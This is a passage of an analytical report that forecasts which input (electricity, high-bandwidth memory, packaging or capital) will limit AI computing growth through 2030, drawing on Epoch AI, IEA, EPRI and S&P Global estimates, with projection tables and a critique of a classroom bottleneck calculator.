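| Training stays in 16-bit numbers | 11 |
| Runs lengthen by 10% a year | 9.6 |
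| Runs stay at 72 days | 17 |
| Compute grows 3× a year | 0.8 |
| Compute grows 5× a year | 18 |

The growth rate of compute matters most because it compounds over six years. Going from 3× to 5× a year raises the answer 21-fold, while no other change in the table raises it more than threefold.

Chips have already improved more than the 2024 calculation required. An H100 does about 0.58 teraFLOP/s per watt of facility power in 16-bit numbers. Rubin, in Nvidia's site design, does 7 in 8-bit numbers, 12 times as much. Epoch AI had expected chips and number formats together to supply a factor of 8 by 2030. With Rubin's 12-fold gain and runs three times as long, the 2 × 10^29 FLOP run would need about 3.8 gigawatts. That result assumes developers can train well in 8-bit numbers and reach 41% of Rubin's rated speed. Reaching 41% is harder on Rubin because its computing speed has grown more than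 its memory bandwidth.

The assumptions also affect each other. If developers refuse to train for longer than 100 days, they may build larger clusters, which makes power demand grow faster, or settle for smaller runs, which makes it grow more slowly. Epoch AI and EPRI named this as a main source of uncertainty in their joint forecast of August 2025.

That forecast uses growth rates instead of a fixed starting run:

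growth in power = growth in compute ÷ (growth in operations per watt × growth in run length)

Epoch AI and EPRI expected compute to grow 4× to 5× a year, operations per watt 1.26× to 1.40×, and run length 1.1× to 1.2×. The middle of each range implies that power would grow by 4.5 ÷ (1.33 × 1.15), or 2.9× a year. The power of leading runs had grown 2.2× a year. Epoch AI and EPRI used these two rates as the ends of their range and concluded that the largest run in 2030 would draw 4 to 16 gigawatts. Over five years, the difference between the rates compounds to that fourfold spread.

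### Forecasts of sites, companies and the world

Published forecasts for 2030 range from a few gigawatts to several hundred, mainly because they describe different things. In April 2025, Epoch AI projected that the leading AI supercomputer of June 2030 would have 2 million chips, cost $200 billion and need 9 gigawatts. According to PYMNTS's *AI Supercomputers May Run Into Power Constraints by 2030*, the researchers thought industry could probably supply the chips and the money, but noted that no existing industrial site draws that much power.

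| Forecast | What it covers | 2030 |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, 2024 | Largest training run | 6 gigawatts |
| Epoch AI, April 2025 | Largest single site | 9 gigawatts |
| Epoch AI and EPRI, August 2025 | Largest training run | 4–16 gigawatts |
| Epoch AI and EPRI, August 2025 | All AI data centres | Over 100 gigawatts |
| RAND, 2025 | All AI data centres | Up to 327 gigawatts |
| IEA, 2026 | All data centres, AI or not | 950 terawatt-hours |

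ITU's *The Annual AI Governance Report 2025* (2025) quotes RAND's projection that AI data centres will need 68 gigawatts by 2027. The projection is based on chip supply continuing to grow exponentially.

The IEA forecasts energy, so we have to convert its figures to power to compare them with the other forecasts. Dividing by the 8,760 hours in a year gives an average of 55 gigawatts in 2025 (from 485 terawatt-hours) and 108 gigawatts in 2030 (from 950 terawatt-hours). Capacity must be larger than this average use.

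The IEA expects electricity use by AI-focused data centres to triple by 2030, growing 1.25× a year. Tripling Epoch AI's 30 gigawatts gives 90 gigawatts, close to the "over 100" of Epoch AI and EPRI. If AI sites keep drawing 60% to 80% of their capacity, 90 gigawatts would use between 470 and 630 terawatt-hours a year, or half to two-thirds of what the IEA expects for all data centres worldwide. RAND's 327 gigawatts would use at least 1,700 terawatt-hours, almost twice that total.

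The IEA's central case, in which AI's electricity use grows 1.25× a year, implies a marked slowdown in AI computing. Electricity use at AI-focused sites grew 50% in 2025, and five more years at that pace would multiply it by 7.6. With electricity use growing at the IEA's rate, operations per watt would have to double every year for sales of compute to keep growing 2.5× a year. If operations per watt improve at their long-run rate of 1.28× to 1.40× a year, compute could grow only 1.6× to 1.75× a year. From the H100 to Rubin, facility power per unit of 8-bit compute fell about sixfold in four years, or 1.57× a year, which would allow compute to grow about 2× a year.

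In 2025, the IEA's *Energy demand from AI* forecast that data centres would use 945 terawatt-hours of electricity in 2030. It also gave three other cases, covering faster adoption, better efficiency and energy bottlenecks. A year later the IEA's forecast was almost the same, although companies had greatly increased their investment. The IEA attributes this to bottlenecks in energy equipment and chipmaking, which make the faster scenarios less likely before 2030. It sees more room for growth afterwards.

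At the other extreme, if the recent trend continued and AI's power needs doubled every year from 30 gigawatts, they would reach 960 gigawatts at the end of 2030. The whole United States has about 1,200 gigawatts of generating capacity.

### Why AI can outgrow the grid for a while

National electricity systems grow slowly. Between 2000 and 2010, the busiest recent period for new gas plants in the US, companies added a net 25 gigawatts of gas capacity a year, about 2% of the country's present generating capacity from all sources. At that rate, total capacity grows almost linearly for a decade. AI's power use can grow much faster while it is a small part of the total, because it can take a rising share of new supply and of capacity that other users leave idle.

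Epoch AI used this reasoning in 2024 to forecast how much power AI could get in the US. It assumed that the power for all data centres would grow 15% a year from 40 gigawatts, that the power for non-AI data centres would grow 8% a year from 37 gigawatts, and that the difference would be available for AI.

| Year | All data centres (gigawatts) | Other uses | AI | Growth in AI | AI's share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
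| 0 | 40 | 37 | 3 | | 8% |
| 1 | 46 | 40 | 6 | 2.0× | 13% |
| 2 | 53 | 43 | 10 | 1.6× | 18% |
| 3 | 61 | 47 | 14 | 1.5× | 23% |
| 4 | 70 | 50 | 20 | 1.4× | 28% |
| 5 | 80 | 54 | 26 | 1.3× | 32% |
| 6 | 93 | 59 | 34 | 1.3× | 37% |

Epoch AI rounded the result for 2030 to 30 gigawatts, a tenfold rise that averages 47% a year. AI's annual growth falls from 2.0× to 1.3× over the period, even though data centres as a whole grow at a steady 15% a year. AI's growth would keep falling towards 15% unless AI displaced the other uses.

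The same thing happens on the grid, where spare capacity is the cushion. S&P Global estimates that US power plants have about 70 gigawatts to spare in the most constrained hours, and expects that surplus to last for the next few years, excluding demand from data centres. Suppose that AI in the US had 15 gigawatts at the end of 2025, half the world total, and doubled every year, and that it could use all of the surplus plus 25 gigawatts a year from extra plants that companies built for it.

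| End of year | Extra power AI needs since 2025 (gigawatts) | Extra power available |
|---|---|---|
| 2026 | 15 | 95 |
| 2027 | 45 | 120 |
| 2028 | 105 | 145 |
| 2029 | 225 | 170 |

During 2029, AI's power needs exceed what the two sources can supply. If AI could get only half the power from each source, this would happen during 2028, so doubling the supply delays the shortfall by about a year. Once the supply is used up, AI could add only 25 gigawatts a year to a total of about 185, so its power use would grow by 14% a year at first and then more slowly. If its power needs instead grew 1.5× a year, AI would need 99 extra gigawatts by the end of 2030, and the sources could supply 195.

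Both supply estimates in this example are generous, because other users also want new power and builders would have to match the pace of the 2000s immediately.

### What can add power, and how quickly

Data centres are quicker to build than most of the equipment that powers them.

| Item | Time to build or obtain |
|---|---|
| Large AI data centre | Under two years |
| Gas or solar plant | Under two years, once the builder has the equipment |
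| Transformer | Up to two years |
| Plants above 3 gigawatts | About five years |
| Connection of a new plant to the US grid | About five years on average |
| Transmission line | About ten years |

The first figure is from Epoch AI's *AI data centers*, and the others are from Epoch AI's 2024 report. IEA's *Key questions on energy and AI* (2026) shows gas turbines, transformers, grid connections and new transmission lines alongside memory and advanced packaging on a timeline of bottlenecks that runs to six years.

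S&P Global expects 85 gigawatts of new data-centre requests by 2030. Grids keep a reserve for breakdowns and extreme weather, so meeting that demand would take about 100 gigawatts of generating capacity, 30 more than the surplus of 70. The surplus is also in the wrong places, because spare plants in distant states cannot supply the main data-centre regions without new transmission lines. Northern Virginia, the largest cluster of data centres, had 5 gigawatts of peak capacity in 2024, according to Epoch AI, and plans by local utilities pointed to about 10 by 2030.

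Existing plants can sometimes serve a data centre directly. Amazon owns a campus beside a 2.5-gigawatt nuclear plant in Pennsylvania and contracted for up to 960 megawatts of its output. Two utilities objected that Amazon would avoid paying its share of grid costs, and tried to limit it to 300 megawatts. Owners have already sold much of the output of other large plants under long contracts. Coal plants could supply more power, since they ran at about half their capacity in 2024, down from about 70% in 2008, but they emit far more carbon than gas plants.

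Gas turbine orders rose 70% in 2025. Cipher's *Here are four fast solutions in the current 'race' for power* describes a backlog that lasts until 2030. Jigar Shah, who ran the US Energy Department's loan office under President Biden, told Cipher that solar power with batteries is the only way to meet the growth in demand. Neil Chatterjee, an energy regulator in Trump's first administration, agreed but thought some gas would also be necessary.

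Data centre developers in the US are building on-site gas plants to avoid the wait for a grid connection. Using satellite tracking, the IEA found that about a fifth of these projects had begun clearing land or building. A grid can cover the failure of one plant with hundreds of others, but a site that runs only on its own plant needs backup generators, so it needs 30% to 70% more generating capacity than its load. The IEA expects on-site gas to power 15 to 27 gigawatts of data centres by 2030, mostly in the US. If that range refers to generating capacity rather than load, it would support only about 9 to 21 gigawatts of data centres. Turbines are also scarce, and the IEA doubts that on-site gas is always faster than waiting for a grid connection.

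An AI server's power draw can swing by more than half its rated power within a second, so operators install batteries to smooth it. The IEA estimates that data centres could have 20 to 25 gigawatts of batteries by 2030. These would not replace power plants. If 25 gigawatts of batteries could run for four hours, they would hold 100 gigawatt-hours, which 90 gigawatts of AI data centres would use in a little over an hour. The batteries could still help at the few moments when a grid is short of power.

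The most optimistic estimates of supply rely on data centres cutting their demand during the few hours when the grid is under greatest strain. Council on Foreign Relations' *America May Not Need a Massive Energy Build-Out* reports a Duke University finding that the existing US system could already power very large additions of data centres. Ostrovsky cites a figure of 76 gigawatts of extra room if data centres cut their yearly consumption by 0.25%, equivalent to a full shutdown for 22 hours a year, by partly shutting down at peak times. The lost computing would be worth very little, so the obstacles must be engineering and connection rules. Ostrovsky notes that data centres would already be doing this if it were easy. The IEA wants grid operators to offer quicker connections to customers who agree to such cuts. The 76 gigawatts and S&P Global's 70 should not be added together, because both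 measure room under much the same peaks.

### Connection requests that count one data centre several times

Requests for grid connections, like chip orders, can count the same demand more than once, because a request costs much less than a data centre. If a developer who wants one gigawatt applies to four utilities, a national total of these requests includes four gigawatts.

No single utility can correct for duplicate requests. If a developer asks four utilities for the same gigawatt, each could count the request as a quarter of a gigawatt. That would make the national total right, but each region will eventually have to supply either the whole gigawatt or nothing. If all four prepare for the whole gigawatt, they build three gigawatts too many, and if each builds a quarter, the one the developer chooses is short by three-quarters of a gigawatt. Duplicates also lengthen the wait for everyone,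 which gives developers another reason to apply in several places, so the queue can grow quickly while real demand grows slowly.

Planners' forecasts of five-year growth in US peak demand have kept rising, reaching 166 gigawatts in 2025, according to Foley & Lardner's *The Great Power Up*. Demand is certainly growing, but it's unclear how much of the rise in forecasts comes from projects that developers will never build. Connection requests also overstate the load of sites that do get built, because developers often ask for more power than they need at first and fill the buildings over several years.

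In *Giant data center power plans reach extreme levels* (2026), Uptime Institute expects developers to build half of the proposed data centres above 100 megawatts, and half of those built to reach their planned power. It concludes that operators will use 25% of the planned power, which leaves out any power used by the built sites that fall short. If those sites reached half of their planned power on average, the total would be 37.5%. The estimate covers every reason for failure, including lack of money and local opposition, and does not count duplicates separately.

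Discounting requests for power that may never be used can turn a projected shortage into a surplus. If only 25% of S&P Global's 85 gigawatts of requests became actual load, the US would need about 25 gigawatts to meet it, including reserves, leaving 45 gigawatts of the surplus. This is the most favourable case, because S&P Global may already have removed some doubtful projects.

Grid connection queues can also miss demand, because projects that generate all their power off the grid don't need a connection. *Giant data centers* (Uptime Institute, 2026) reports that the largest projects proposed in the first half of 2026 planned to do this. For the next two years, counting construction sites gives a better forecast than counting connection requests. Epoch AI lists a planned data centre only after construction has started and the project has a significant chance of completion.

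### The 2024 supply forecast against the record of 2026

At 47% growth a year, Epoch AI's forecast implies 9.5 gigawatts of AI capacity in the US at the end of 2026. Estimates based on the sites it tracks are higher. In September 2026, the 86 sites it tracked held about 44% of the world's AI compute. If the 96 sites tracked in November held the same share of power, the world had about 34 gigawatts of IT power for AI. Epoch AI and EPRI assumed that the US has half of the world's AI capacity, which would make the US total 17 gigawatts, nearly twice the forecast. Even if the US had only a third, its total would be 11 gigawatts, still above the forecast.

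Growth from 3 gigawatts at the end of 2023 to 17 gigawatts is about 1.8× a year. At that rate the US would pass 30 gigawatts in late 2027, three years before the forecast date. Epoch AI had deliberately chosen a cautious method, which assumed that supply would grow no more than utilities and independent analysts already expected.

Forecasts of AI's power needs depend on an uncertain starting level. In August 2025, Epoch AI and EPRI used a baseline of 5 gigawatts for AI in the US. Five months later, Epoch AI's estimate of 30 gigawatts worldwide implied about 15 gigawatts in the US. Most of the difference came from a change in method rather than new capacity. At a growth rate of 1.8× a year, a threefold error in the starting level moves a forecast date by almost two years.

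The 2024 forecast for a single developer is harder to judge. Epoch AI's central estimate was that the best-supplied company would have a third of the 30 gigawatts of US AI capacity and could devote 80% of that share to one training run. The run would then use about 8 gigawatts, within a range of 2 to 45. OpenAI already had 1.9 gigawatts for all purposes at the end of 2025, so the lower end of the range now looks easy to reach. The forecast underestimated the total supply, but the shares it assumed look too high. OpenAI's 1.7 million H100-equivalents were about 11% of the world's operating total. Even if OpenAI gave one run all of its research and development compute, which is half of its total, the run would use only about 5.5% of the world's AI capacity. At that share, an 8-gigawatt run would need about 145 gigawatts of AI capacity worldwide.

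Epoch AI expected single campuses of 1 to 5 gigawatts by 2030. Amazon's New Carlisle site already has 1.04 gigawatts of IT power, or about 1.2 gigawatts for the whole facility. Epoch AI finds that the power of the largest site has doubled every ten months since mid-2024. If that continued from October 2026, the largest site in June 2030 would have 22 gigawatts of IT power, more than twice the 9 gigawatts that Epoch AI projected in 2025.

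Plans for new sites suggest slower growth. The largest site under construction is Microsoft's in Wisconsin, which should reach 2.26 gigawatts of IT power in May 2028. That is growth of 1.65× a year from New Carlisle, a rate that would give 6.5 gigawatts in June 2030, or 8 to 9 with cooling. This estimate matches the 2025 projection, but it may be too low, because a company can still start a larger site in the coming months and open it in 2028. OpenAI's Stargate project is planned to exceed 9 gigawatts across several sites by 2029. It had 0.3 gigawatts running in April 2026, according to Epoch AI. Reaching 9 gigawatts by the end of 2029 requires growth of 2.5× a year.

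### Is power scarce?

The best-known evidence that power limits AI is a remark by Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive. In autumn 2025, the host of the BG2 podcast asked whether the industry might end up with too much compute. Nadella replied that the biggest problem was power, and the ability to finish buildings fast enough close to power. He said Microsoft might have chips in inventory that it could not plug in, because "I don't have warm shells to plug into" (Tom's Hardware, *Microsoft CEO says the company doesn't have enough electricity*). A warm shell is a building that has electricity and water and lacks only the computers.

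Nadella's remark is strong evidence that one large buyer had more chips than powered buildings at that time. It does not show that the US was short of power plants, although the headline on that report is about electricity. Slow construction, a late transformer or a missing grid connection can cause a shortage of powered buildings even in a region with plenty of generation.

CSIS's *The Electricity Supply Bottleneck on U.S. AI Dominance* argues that electricity is the tightest constraint on US computing capacity. Its central measure is "speed-to-power", the time a data centre waits for electricity. Works in Progress also calls electricity the primary bottleneck, but attributes this to slow grid connections.

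The opposing argument is based on cost. A gas plant without carbon capture costs about $900 per kilowatt, so the capacity for one H100 costs about $1,500, while the chip costs about $30,000. Epoch AI's 2024 report included carbon capture, which raises the plant cost per H100 to about $4,000, and added $2,000 for running the plant. Power then costs 20% as much as the chips. Epoch AI expected this to rise to 40% by 2030, because a dollar would buy eight times as many FLOP/s while each FLOP/s would need a quarter of the power.

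The 20% figure is too low for a chip's whole life. At the 17 cents per kilowatt-hour that Epoch AI assumed, $2,000 covers about nine months of electricity for an H100. Four years at 70% of peak power would cost about $7,000, bringing the total closer to 37% of the chip's price. Power would still cost less than the chip. Epoch AI's *Is almost everyone wrong about America's AI power problem?* (December 2025) argues that power is less of a bottleneck than most people think.

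The two positions are compatible if time is the scarce resource. Compute per dollar has improved by 1.3× to 1.49× a year, so an H100 waiting in a warehouse loses about 2% to 3% of its value each month, or $650 to $980. On-site gas turbines to power it would cost $2,000 to $2,600, including the extra capacity that the IEA considers necessary. A developer who could get them would recover that cost if they let the chip start running two to four months sooner, while a grid connection can take years. This explains why companies pay for expensive on-site power even though electricity remains cheap compared with chips. However, paying more does not increase the supply of turbines when manufacturers have already sold their output for years ahead.

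So far, power supply has followed demand. AI capacity in the US has outgrown the 2024 forecast, and the largest sites have kept getting bigger. This growth doesn't show how fast companies would have built with unlimited power, because the capacity that got built already reflects the delays. A count of chips that owners have received but not switched on would be better evidence. Epoch AI estimates that 4 million H100-equivalents were idle at the end of 2025, but it derived that figure by assuming a one-quarter delay between sale and use. If power were holding chips back, the real delay would be longer, and it would grow as chip sales further outpaced the supply of data centers ready to run them.

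## Deciding which constraint binds first

Forecasters can use the smallest-input rule to predict what will limit AI computing worldwide if they project the supply of each input and allow for errors in the growth rates.

### The procedure

1. Convert every supply into the H100-equivalents it could support at the end of a year.
2. Project each one forward with a growth rate and a range around that rate.
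3. Take the smallest figure in each year as the forecast of usable compute.
4. Repeat the calculation thousands of times with rates drawn at random from the ranges, and count how often each input comes out smallest.

| Input | H100-equivalents it could support at the end of a year |
|---|---|
| Power | Facility watts available ÷ facility watts per H100-equivalent |
| HBM | Chips already installed + (gigabytes made that year × packaging yield ÷ gigabytes per H100-equivalent) |
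| Packaging | Chips already installed + (wafers that year × H100-equivalents per wafer) |
| Money | Chips already installed + (that year's budget ÷ full cost per H100-equivalent) |

The last three rows add the chips already installed, because those inputs go only into new ones. The money row stands for demand.

### A first pass with growth rates alone

If compute grows 2.5× a year and chips do 1.28× as much work per watt each year, AI needs 2.5 ÷ 1.28 = 1.95× as much power every year. Epoch AI measured nearly the same growth in leading AI supercomputers, whose power requirements doubled each year while their performance grew 2.5×.

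The table starts from Epoch AI's figure of 30 gigawatts for all AI chips at the end of 2025. The second column of needs assumes that facility power per unit of 8-bit compute falls 1.57× a year, the rate between the H100 and Rubin. The slow supply path uses the growth the IEA expects in AI's electricity use (1.25×), the middle path uses the growth it measured at AI-focused sites in 2025 (1.5×), and the fast path uses the rough growth of US AI capacity since 2023 (1.8×).

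| End of year | Need at 1.28× efficiency (gigawatts) | Need at 1.57× | Slow supply | Middle supply | Fast supply |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2026 | 59 | 48 | 38 | 45 | 54 |
| 2027 | 114 | 76 | 47 | 68 | 97 |
| 2028 | 223 | 121 | 59 | 101 | 175 |
| 2029 | 437 | 193 | 73 | 152 | 315 |
| 2030 | 853 | 307 | 92 | 228 | 567 |

At an efficiency rate of 1.28×, even the fast supply forecast falls short within a year. At 1.57×, the fast forecast is enough throughout, and the middle forecast falls short by a quarter in 2030. Choosing between these two defensible rates therefore matters about as much as choosing between two supply forecasts.

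The sites that Epoch AI tracked in November 2026 imply about 45 gigawatts of facility power worldwide. That is closer to 48 than to 59, which supports the higher efficiency rate, although delays in getting power could also have lowered the figure.

The first pass starts every column at 30 gigawatts, as if supply had exactly matched need at the end of 2025, and better growth rates can't fix that flaw. Epoch AI calculated that figure from chip sales, so it measures need, and nobody has published how much more power operators could have switched on. Because the first pass assumes no spare supply at the start, whichever quantity grows more slowly seems to run short at once.

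### Adding memory

A fuller version starts from the end of 2026. If the 20 million H100-equivalents sold by the end of 2025 grew 2.5-fold, the world had about 50 million by then. Memory was short in 2026, so assume it could support only those 50 million. Assume power had some slack, with 45 gigawatts in use and 54 available, which would be enough for 60 million. The slack is a guess, and the random draws below vary it.

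Epoch AI's 2024 report quotes an analyst firm's estimate that output of high-bandwidth memory (HBM) will grow 45% a year from 2023 to 2028. From the B300 to Rubin, 8-bit arithmetic speed per gigabyte of memory rose 1.87× a year and bandwidth per gigabyte rose 1.55×. If performance per gigabyte grows 1.72× a year, a rate between the two, then the combined performance of the chips that each year's memory can equip grows 1.45 × 1.72 = 2.5× a year. For power, the middle growth rate of 1.5× a year and an efficiency gain of 1.4× give 2.1× a year.

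The linear columns use the same gains per gigabyte and per watt, but assume that memory makers raise their yearly output by a fixed number of gigabytes each year and that operators add 18 gigawatts of power each year. Both amounts equal the increases the exponential paths imply for 2026.

| End of year | Memory, exponential (million H100-equivalents) | Power, exponential | Memory, linear | Power, linear |
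|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2026 | 50 | 60 | 50 | 60 |
| 2027 | 125 | 126 | 118 | 112 |
| 2028 | 313 | 265 | 262 | 196 |
| 2029 | 781 | 556 | 559 | 329 |
| 2030 | 1,953 | 1,167 | 1,153 | 538 |

If supplies grow exponentially, memory is the limit until the end of 2027 and power is the limit from 2028. If they grow linearly, power becomes the limit only a few months earlier, during 2027, but the world can run less than half as much compute in 2030. Compute still grows ninefold in four years on the linear path, because each gigawatt runs more compute as chips improve.

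Linear growth in power supply is a serious possibility. It reaches 126 gigawatts in 2030, which fits the forecast of "over 100" from Epoch AI and EPRI, while the exponential path reaches 273. According to Epoch AI's *AI chips*, 72% of AI compute sold since 2022 has gone to the US. If that share holds, the exponential path needs about 158 more gigawatts there by 2030. S&P Global's 70 gigawatts of spare capacity, plus 25 a year from new plants, would provide about 170, so the exponential path would use almost all of a generous estimate of supply.

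### Repeating it with random draws

A single table doesn't show how easily the order of the constraints could change. The next step is to give each uncertain quantity a range meant to contain the true value 90% of the time.

| Quantity | Middle value | Range |
|---|---|---|
| Power available at the end of 2026, relative to need | 1.2 | 0.9–1.6 |
| Yearly growth in gigawatts | 1.5× | 1.25×–1.8× |
| Yearly growth in compute per watt | 1.4× | 1.25×–1.57× |
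| Yearly growth in the compute that memory can support | 2.5× | 2.0×–3.1× |

A Monte Carlo simulation then repeatedly draws all four quantities from log-normal distributions, which are bell curves on a log scale. This shape suits growth factors because it treats overestimating by a factor of two as just as likely as underestimating by a factor of two. Epoch AI also used log-normal distributions for chip shipments when it estimated the total HBM shipped.

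If supplies grow exponentially, the share of draws in which power is the tighter limit settles at the values below. The slow and fast columns change the middle value for gigawatts to 1.25× and 1.8×, respectively, and keep the ranges proportionally as wide.

| End of year | Slow power | Middle power | Fast power |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2026 | 15% | 15% | 15% |
| 2027 | 75% | 49% | 23% |
| 2028 | 90% | 66% | 32% |
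| 2029 | 93% | 72% | 36% |
| 2030 | 95% | 75% | 39% |

Memory is more likely than power to be the limit in 2026, but power is more likely to be the limit by 2030 unless it keeps growing at its fastest recent pace. The 15% probability that power binds first in 2026 comes almost entirely from the guess about how much slack power has. If power had no slack on average, the probability would be 50%.

These draws treat the four quantities as independent, but a new chip generation usually raises compute per watt and compute per gigabyte together. Drawing the two gains jointly would be more accurate. A good generation would then raise both supplies of compute at once, so which constraint binds first would depend more on how many gigawatts and gigabytes the world produces.

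The draws also leave out limits on spending. If capital budgets stopped growing after 2026 and better chips alone raised yearly sales by 40%, the world would have about 350 million H100-equivalents in 2030, fewer than the power supply in either column of the previous table could support. Spending would be the limit in every year from 2027, and forecasts of a power shortage or a memory shortage would be wrong.

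### Epoch AI's two forecasts for 2030

Epoch AI's 2024 report followed the same procedure but measured each input by the largest training run, in FLOP, that it would allow in 2030.

| Constraint | Supply by 2030 | Largest run (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|
| Power at one campus | 1–5 gigawatts | 10^28 to 3 × 10^29 |
| Power across many sites | 2–45 gigawatts | 2 × 10^28 to 2 × 10^30 |
| Chips | 20–400 million H100-equivalents for training | 10^29 to 5 × 10^30 |
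| Training data | 400 trillion to 20 quadrillion tokens | 6 × 10^28 to 2 × 10^32 |
| Latency wall | | 3 × 10^30 to 10^32 |

Epoch AI concluded that a training run of about 2 × 10^29 FLOP would probably be possible by the end of the decade. That run would exceed GPT-4's training compute by the same factor as GPT-4's exceeded GPT-2's. Power would bind first, followed by chip manufacturing capacity. Epoch's estimate of the available training data includes text, images and video but not synthetic data, which could raise it a great deal.

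The ranking of power ahead of chips was uncertain because the two ranges mostly overlap. If they are 80% intervals, like those in the report's summary chart, and the errors are independent, power would be the tighter limit about three times in four. Epoch AI also thought power might be easier to expand than chip production. Many more companies can build power plants than advanced chip factories, and suppliers could add 100 gigawatts if they planned three to five years ahead.

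In *AI in 2030* (2025), which Google DeepMind commissioned, Epoch AI argued that compute, investment, data, hardware and energy use could all keep growing exponentially until 2030, when the largest models would use 1,000 times as much training compute as those of 2025. It named shortages of chips or energy, a change in investor sentiment and tight regulation as credible reasons for a slowdown, but did not rank the limits.

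If total compute grows 2.3× a year and AI's electricity use grows 1.6×, efficiency must improve 1.44× a year, well above the 1.28× in the 2024 report. Epoch AI estimated that a leading training run uses about 2.5% of the world's installed AI compute while it runs. If runs grow 4.5× a year and installed compute grows 2.3×, that share reaches about 70% after five years. Both trends can last until around 2030, but not much longer.

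So far, shortages have come in a different order from the 2024 ranking. Packaging was tightest in early 2025, HBM by the end of that year, and ordinary DRAM through 2026. At least one large buyer, Microsoft, also had chips but not enough powered buildings to put them in. The ranking could still hold, since it was for a single training run in 2030. The same report listed packaging and HBM as the limits on chip production at the time, and noted that makers had sold nearly all their HBM until 2026.

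Its estimate of chip supply looks cautious now. A training run of 2 × 10^29 FLOP would need almost 20 million H100-equivalents. If one company could get a fifth of the world's supply, there would have to be about 100 million worldwide. If the installed total grows 2.5× a year, it will pass 100 million in late 2027.

### Why growth rates cannot be subtracted

A calculator on a Stanford course page shows how comparing growth rates to find the bottleneck can go wrong. It lists yearly growth rates for four supplies and for demand, treats the slowest-growing supply as the bottleneck, and subtracts demand's growth rate from that supply's. With energy at 15% and demand at 310%, it reports a gap of −295% a year. The page attributes most of the rates to Epoch AI's research, but several do not measure what their labels describe.

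| Rate on the page | Its label | Problem |
|---|---|---|
| Chips, 45% | All FLOP/s manufactured in a year | Epoch AI's estimate for this is 2.5× a year since 2024, or 150% |
| Memory bandwidth, 28% | Improvement between GPU generations | It describes one chip, and the combined bandwidth of all chips shipped grew 4.1× a year, or 310% |
| Network, 35% | Improvement in links between chips | It leaves out growth in the number of links |
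| Energy, 15% | Power available for AI data centres | In the 2024 report, 15% is the growth of all US data centres, and the part left for AI grows about 47% |
| Demand, 310% | All FLOP used for training and inference | It matches the 4.1× growth of a single training run among notable models |

Even with the labels corrected, subtracting the growth rates would be a mistake, because growth compounds. If demand multiplies by 4.1 each year and supply by 1.15, their growth rates differ by 295 percentage points, and the ratio of demand to supply multiplies by 4.1 ÷ 1.15 = 3.6 each year. If demand grows 395% and supply 100%, the difference is still 295 points, but the ratio multiplies by only 2.5. A forecaster therefore can't work out how fast a shortage develops from the difference between the two percentages.

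The starting levels are missing too. If supply begins at 100 times demand, demand takes more than three and a half years to catch up, even if the ratio of demand to supply grows 3.6× a year. So the slowest-growing input need not be the binding one, since it can still be plentiful after years of slow growth.

Finally, the page compares watts with FLOP. Growth in compute has to be divided by growth in compute per watt before it can be compared with growth in power. With consistent measures, the calculation is the one above, in which AI's power needs grow 1.6× to 1.95× a year and its power supply grows 1.25× to 1.8×. Power may still run short, but the gap is far smaller than the 295% figure suggests.

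The calculator also can't produce some of the results described on the page. In one exercise, students raise chip production to 80% and are supposed to see the bottleneck shift to energy, but energy is already the bottleneck at the default settings. Another exercise suggests that supply might catch up if demand growth fell to 100% a year, but with supply growing at the default 15%, it would fall further behind. The page does describe itself as a teaching toy and warns that the factors depend on one another.

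### Signs that an input binds now

Forecasts of the next few years should start from the input that is short today. Three signs help identify it: its price rises much faster than the prices of the inputs used with it, other inputs sit idle for lack of it, and buyers pay to expand its supply.

Higher GPU rental prices do not show which input is scarce. Neither do deals such as the one Epoch AI described in May 2026, in which Anthropic would pay up to $15 billion a year for all of one xAI data centre and part of another.

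| Input | Price | Idle inputs | Buyers paying to expand supply |
|---|---|---|---|
| Memory | The contract price of a DDR5 chip rose 5.5-fold in the 11 months to September 2026 | At the end of 2025, four designers used 97% of HBM but 84% of CoWoS packaging | Customers reportedly offered to pay for SK Hynix's production lines |
| Power | Electricity still costs much less than the chips it runs | Microsoft had chips without powered buildings in autumn 2025 | Developers build gas plants on site, and turbine orders rose 70% in 2025 |
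| Money | Investors charged 8.5% on part of the debt for Anthropic's chips | None known | Suppliers guarantee their customers' debts |

Memory shows all three signs. Chuang (2026), in *Compute is no longer the AI bottleneck. Memory is*, ranked it first in July, and in November Hively (2026), in *There is no end in sight for the GPU supply problem*, still attributed soaring GPU prices to scarce DRAM. eWeek's *AI Chip Bottlenecks Put Enterprise Plans Under Pressure* (2026) named both packaging and memory as bottlenecks in June, but TSMC's expansion has made packaging the weaker candidate.

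The evidence on power is mixed. Idle chips are a better test of a power shortage than prices, because a place in a grid queue has no market price. Epoch AI notes that the cloud company CoreWeave said in May 2025 that installing new hardware took about three months, and that by late 2025 it took only weeks. That would be surprising if power were holding back chips everywhere. Still, Artificial Analysis now ranks AI hardware by the number of agents it can serve per megawatt, because it sees power as an increasingly tight limit. Late 2026 therefore looks like a period of worldwide memory shortage and local power shortages.

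Some people in the industry think money is the real limit. The Information makes the case by combining an estimate from Nvidia's chief executive that a gigawatt of capacity can cost $50 billion with a McKinsey projection of 156 gigawatts of data-centre demand by 2030. Together these imply spending of about $7 trillion. AI capital spending is already near $1 trillion a year, and if it grew 25% a year it would cover that sum between 2027 and 2030. The Information presented the argument alongside a panel of executives from Nebius, CoreWeave and Lambda, which rent out computing and may well find capital scarcer than Google does.

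Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (2026) uses Anthropic as a test case. The company had less than $9 billion in annualised revenue when it announced a $50 billion building programme, yet investors lent nearly that much. They committed $34.5 billion to buy more than a gigawatt of Google's chips, which Anthropic leases. The chip supplier Broadcom guaranteed $30 billion of this, most of it at 5.75% interest, and lenders accepted 8.5% on the unguaranteed $4.5 billion. Investors also lent about $15.2 billion for five data-centre projects with 1.43 gigawatts of capacity.

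This is good evidence that money was not the limit in the first half of 2026. But the loans predate the autumn fall in AI share prices, and they rely on suppliers whose income depends on the boom. A rise in the interest rate on unguaranteed debt would be an early sign that money was becoming the limit.

### Why the limit moves

High prices give buyers a reason to use less of a scarce input and suppliers a reason to make more of it. In *The AI Bullwhip*, the venture capitalist Tunguz (2026) traces the resulting sequence of shortages through GPUs in 2023, memory and flash storage in 2024 and 2025, ordinary processors in late 2025, and hard disks and data centres in 2026. Tunguz argues that each shortage disrupts supply of the next component, with a lag of years. In 2023, for example, buyers concentrated their money on GPUs, and H100 rental prices rose above $9 an hour.

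Buyers can respond to shortages by switching to alternatives. Operators move some stored results from HBM to ordinary DRAM and flash drives, as SemiAnalysis describes. This reduces demand for HBM but increases demand for DRAM and flash, which are also scarce. Customers can also switch to smaller models, which need less of every resource.

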